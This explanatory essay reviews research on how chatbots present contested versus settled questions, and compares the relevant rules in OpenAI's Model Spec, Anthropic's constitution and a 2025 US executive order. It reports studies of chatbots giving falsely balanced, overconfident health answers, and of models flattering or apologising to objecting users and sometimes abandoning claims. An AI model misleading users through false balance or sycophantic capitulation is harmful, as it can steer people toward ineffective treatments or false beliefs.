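Presenting more positions makes an answer worse if some of them have no good evidence. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, an audit by Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, tested chatbots for this fault. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. An answer counted as problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. According to BMJ Group's *Half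 of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the scoring focused particularly on false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

HealthDay reports that two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. A list may encourage false balance by giving proven and unproven treatments the same format, though open-ended prompts also leave more room for other errors. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

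The answers consistently sounded confident, and the chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. A chatbot can therefore combine false balance and overconfidence in the same answer by giving a weak claim as much space as a strong one and stating both confidently.

The 49.6% covers every kind of fault, so it doesn't show how common false balance was. The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The companies have since replaced the tested versions.

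A user's doubts might also lead a model to present settled science as an open debate. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* with three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some prompts asked about established facts on climate change, vaccine safety or evolution, and others stated a myth as the user's own view. Cheon kept the questions the same, varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 replies to single prompts.

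When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, no model responded by presenting the two sides as equally supported. Llama asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often, at a rate of 0.185, up from 0.066. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054, though its tone softened, and Mistral's rate hardly changed. In paired comparisons of Llama's replies, a judge found the reply to the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

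Mistral's answers may have stayed stable for a different reason than Llama's. Probes separated neutral from strongly sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral largely fails to represent the user's scepticism, so its stable answers are weak evidence that it can resist pressure.

Llama's assertiveness was also inconsistent. On vaccines, it rebutted myths less assertively when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, its average assertiveness barely moved, because it became less assertive when stating facts but more assertive when correcting myths.

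These results seem to conflict with those of Koneru and colleagues, who found that Mistral-7B gave in easily to users who appealed to leading scientists, but the two studies measured different things. Koneru and colleagues asked how confident the official assessments were in particular findings, while Cheon mainly counted wording that asserted or weakened the consensus. A model could keep saying that humans are warming the climate and still misreport how confident scientists are about a specific effect.

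### What the written rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the early 2025 version, OpenAI said its models should avoid steering users with an agenda. It said they should be objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective.

Users and developers can change many of these defaults. Under the October 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override a user-level default, but cues such as the user's history can be enough to override a guideline. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the early 2025 version, where objectivity was a user-level default and expressing uncertainty was a guideline. Under those levels, a campaign group could instruct a chatbot to argue only one side of the minimum wage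 debate, and a user's habit of asking for short answers might be enough to remove the hedges. OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Contested questions often contain such premises. "Why does a higher minimum wage destroy jobs?" assumes one side of a dispute, so a model accepts that side if it simply answers and takes the other if it calls the premise false. "Why doesn't carbon dioxide affect the climate?" rests on a false premise, which the model should correct.

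Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and, by default, not volunteer its own opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

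President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle requires ideological neutrality and lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

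These rules differ in how they separate settled questions from open ones. Anthropic and the executive order both refer to the state of the evidence, so widespread denial would not by itself make the cause of climate change an open question. Such denial could make it one under the definition by Sorensen and colleagues. OpenAI's default of objectivity doesn't by itself determine which questions are open.

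They also give the decision to different people. OpenAI and Anthropic decide when they write the rules and train their models, though OpenAI lets users and developers change some of the results. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues for AI that more people can understand and help shape. Under the executive order, a federal agency, as the customer, judges whether a model complies, which includes judging what information is reliable. An agency whose leaders reject mainstream climate science could judge the same answer differently under the same contract wording than one whose leaders accept it.

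### What readers make of such answers

Rules that call for balance or uncertainty help only if readers understand the resulting answer. The uncertain wording that Steyvers and colleagues tested lowered people's confidence in an answer, but a phrase such as "I am not sure" is much easier to interpret than a survey of competing studies. All the chatbot answers in the *BMJ Open* audit already scored as difficult to read, at about a college reading level. Adding positions and qualifications could make them harder to read, unless the answer begins with a plain statement such as "Economists disagree about this".

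People may also prefer answers that show less disagreement. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues tended to rate assertive texts as higher quality. However, they were not using the texts to make a decision, and someone choosing a treatment may care more about hearing the doubts. Sorensen and colleagues note that preference training would encourage Overton pluralism only as far as users prefer it, and call for more research on whether the training does encourage it.

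Readers can also find out about a disagreement by objecting to a model's answer, but an apology in the reply is a poor sign that the model has changed its answer. Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies to simulated objections such as "That's completely false". The models apologised to the user, praised them or aligned with them in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Even when a model explicitly apologised, it kept its claim 59% of the time.

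Models also differ in how often they abandon a claim after an objection. GPT-5.2, which had also helped write the questions, did so in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. These rates don't show which model responded better, because abandoning a claim is right if the claim was wrong. The objections came from templates, so the experiment can't show how real users would have understood the replies.
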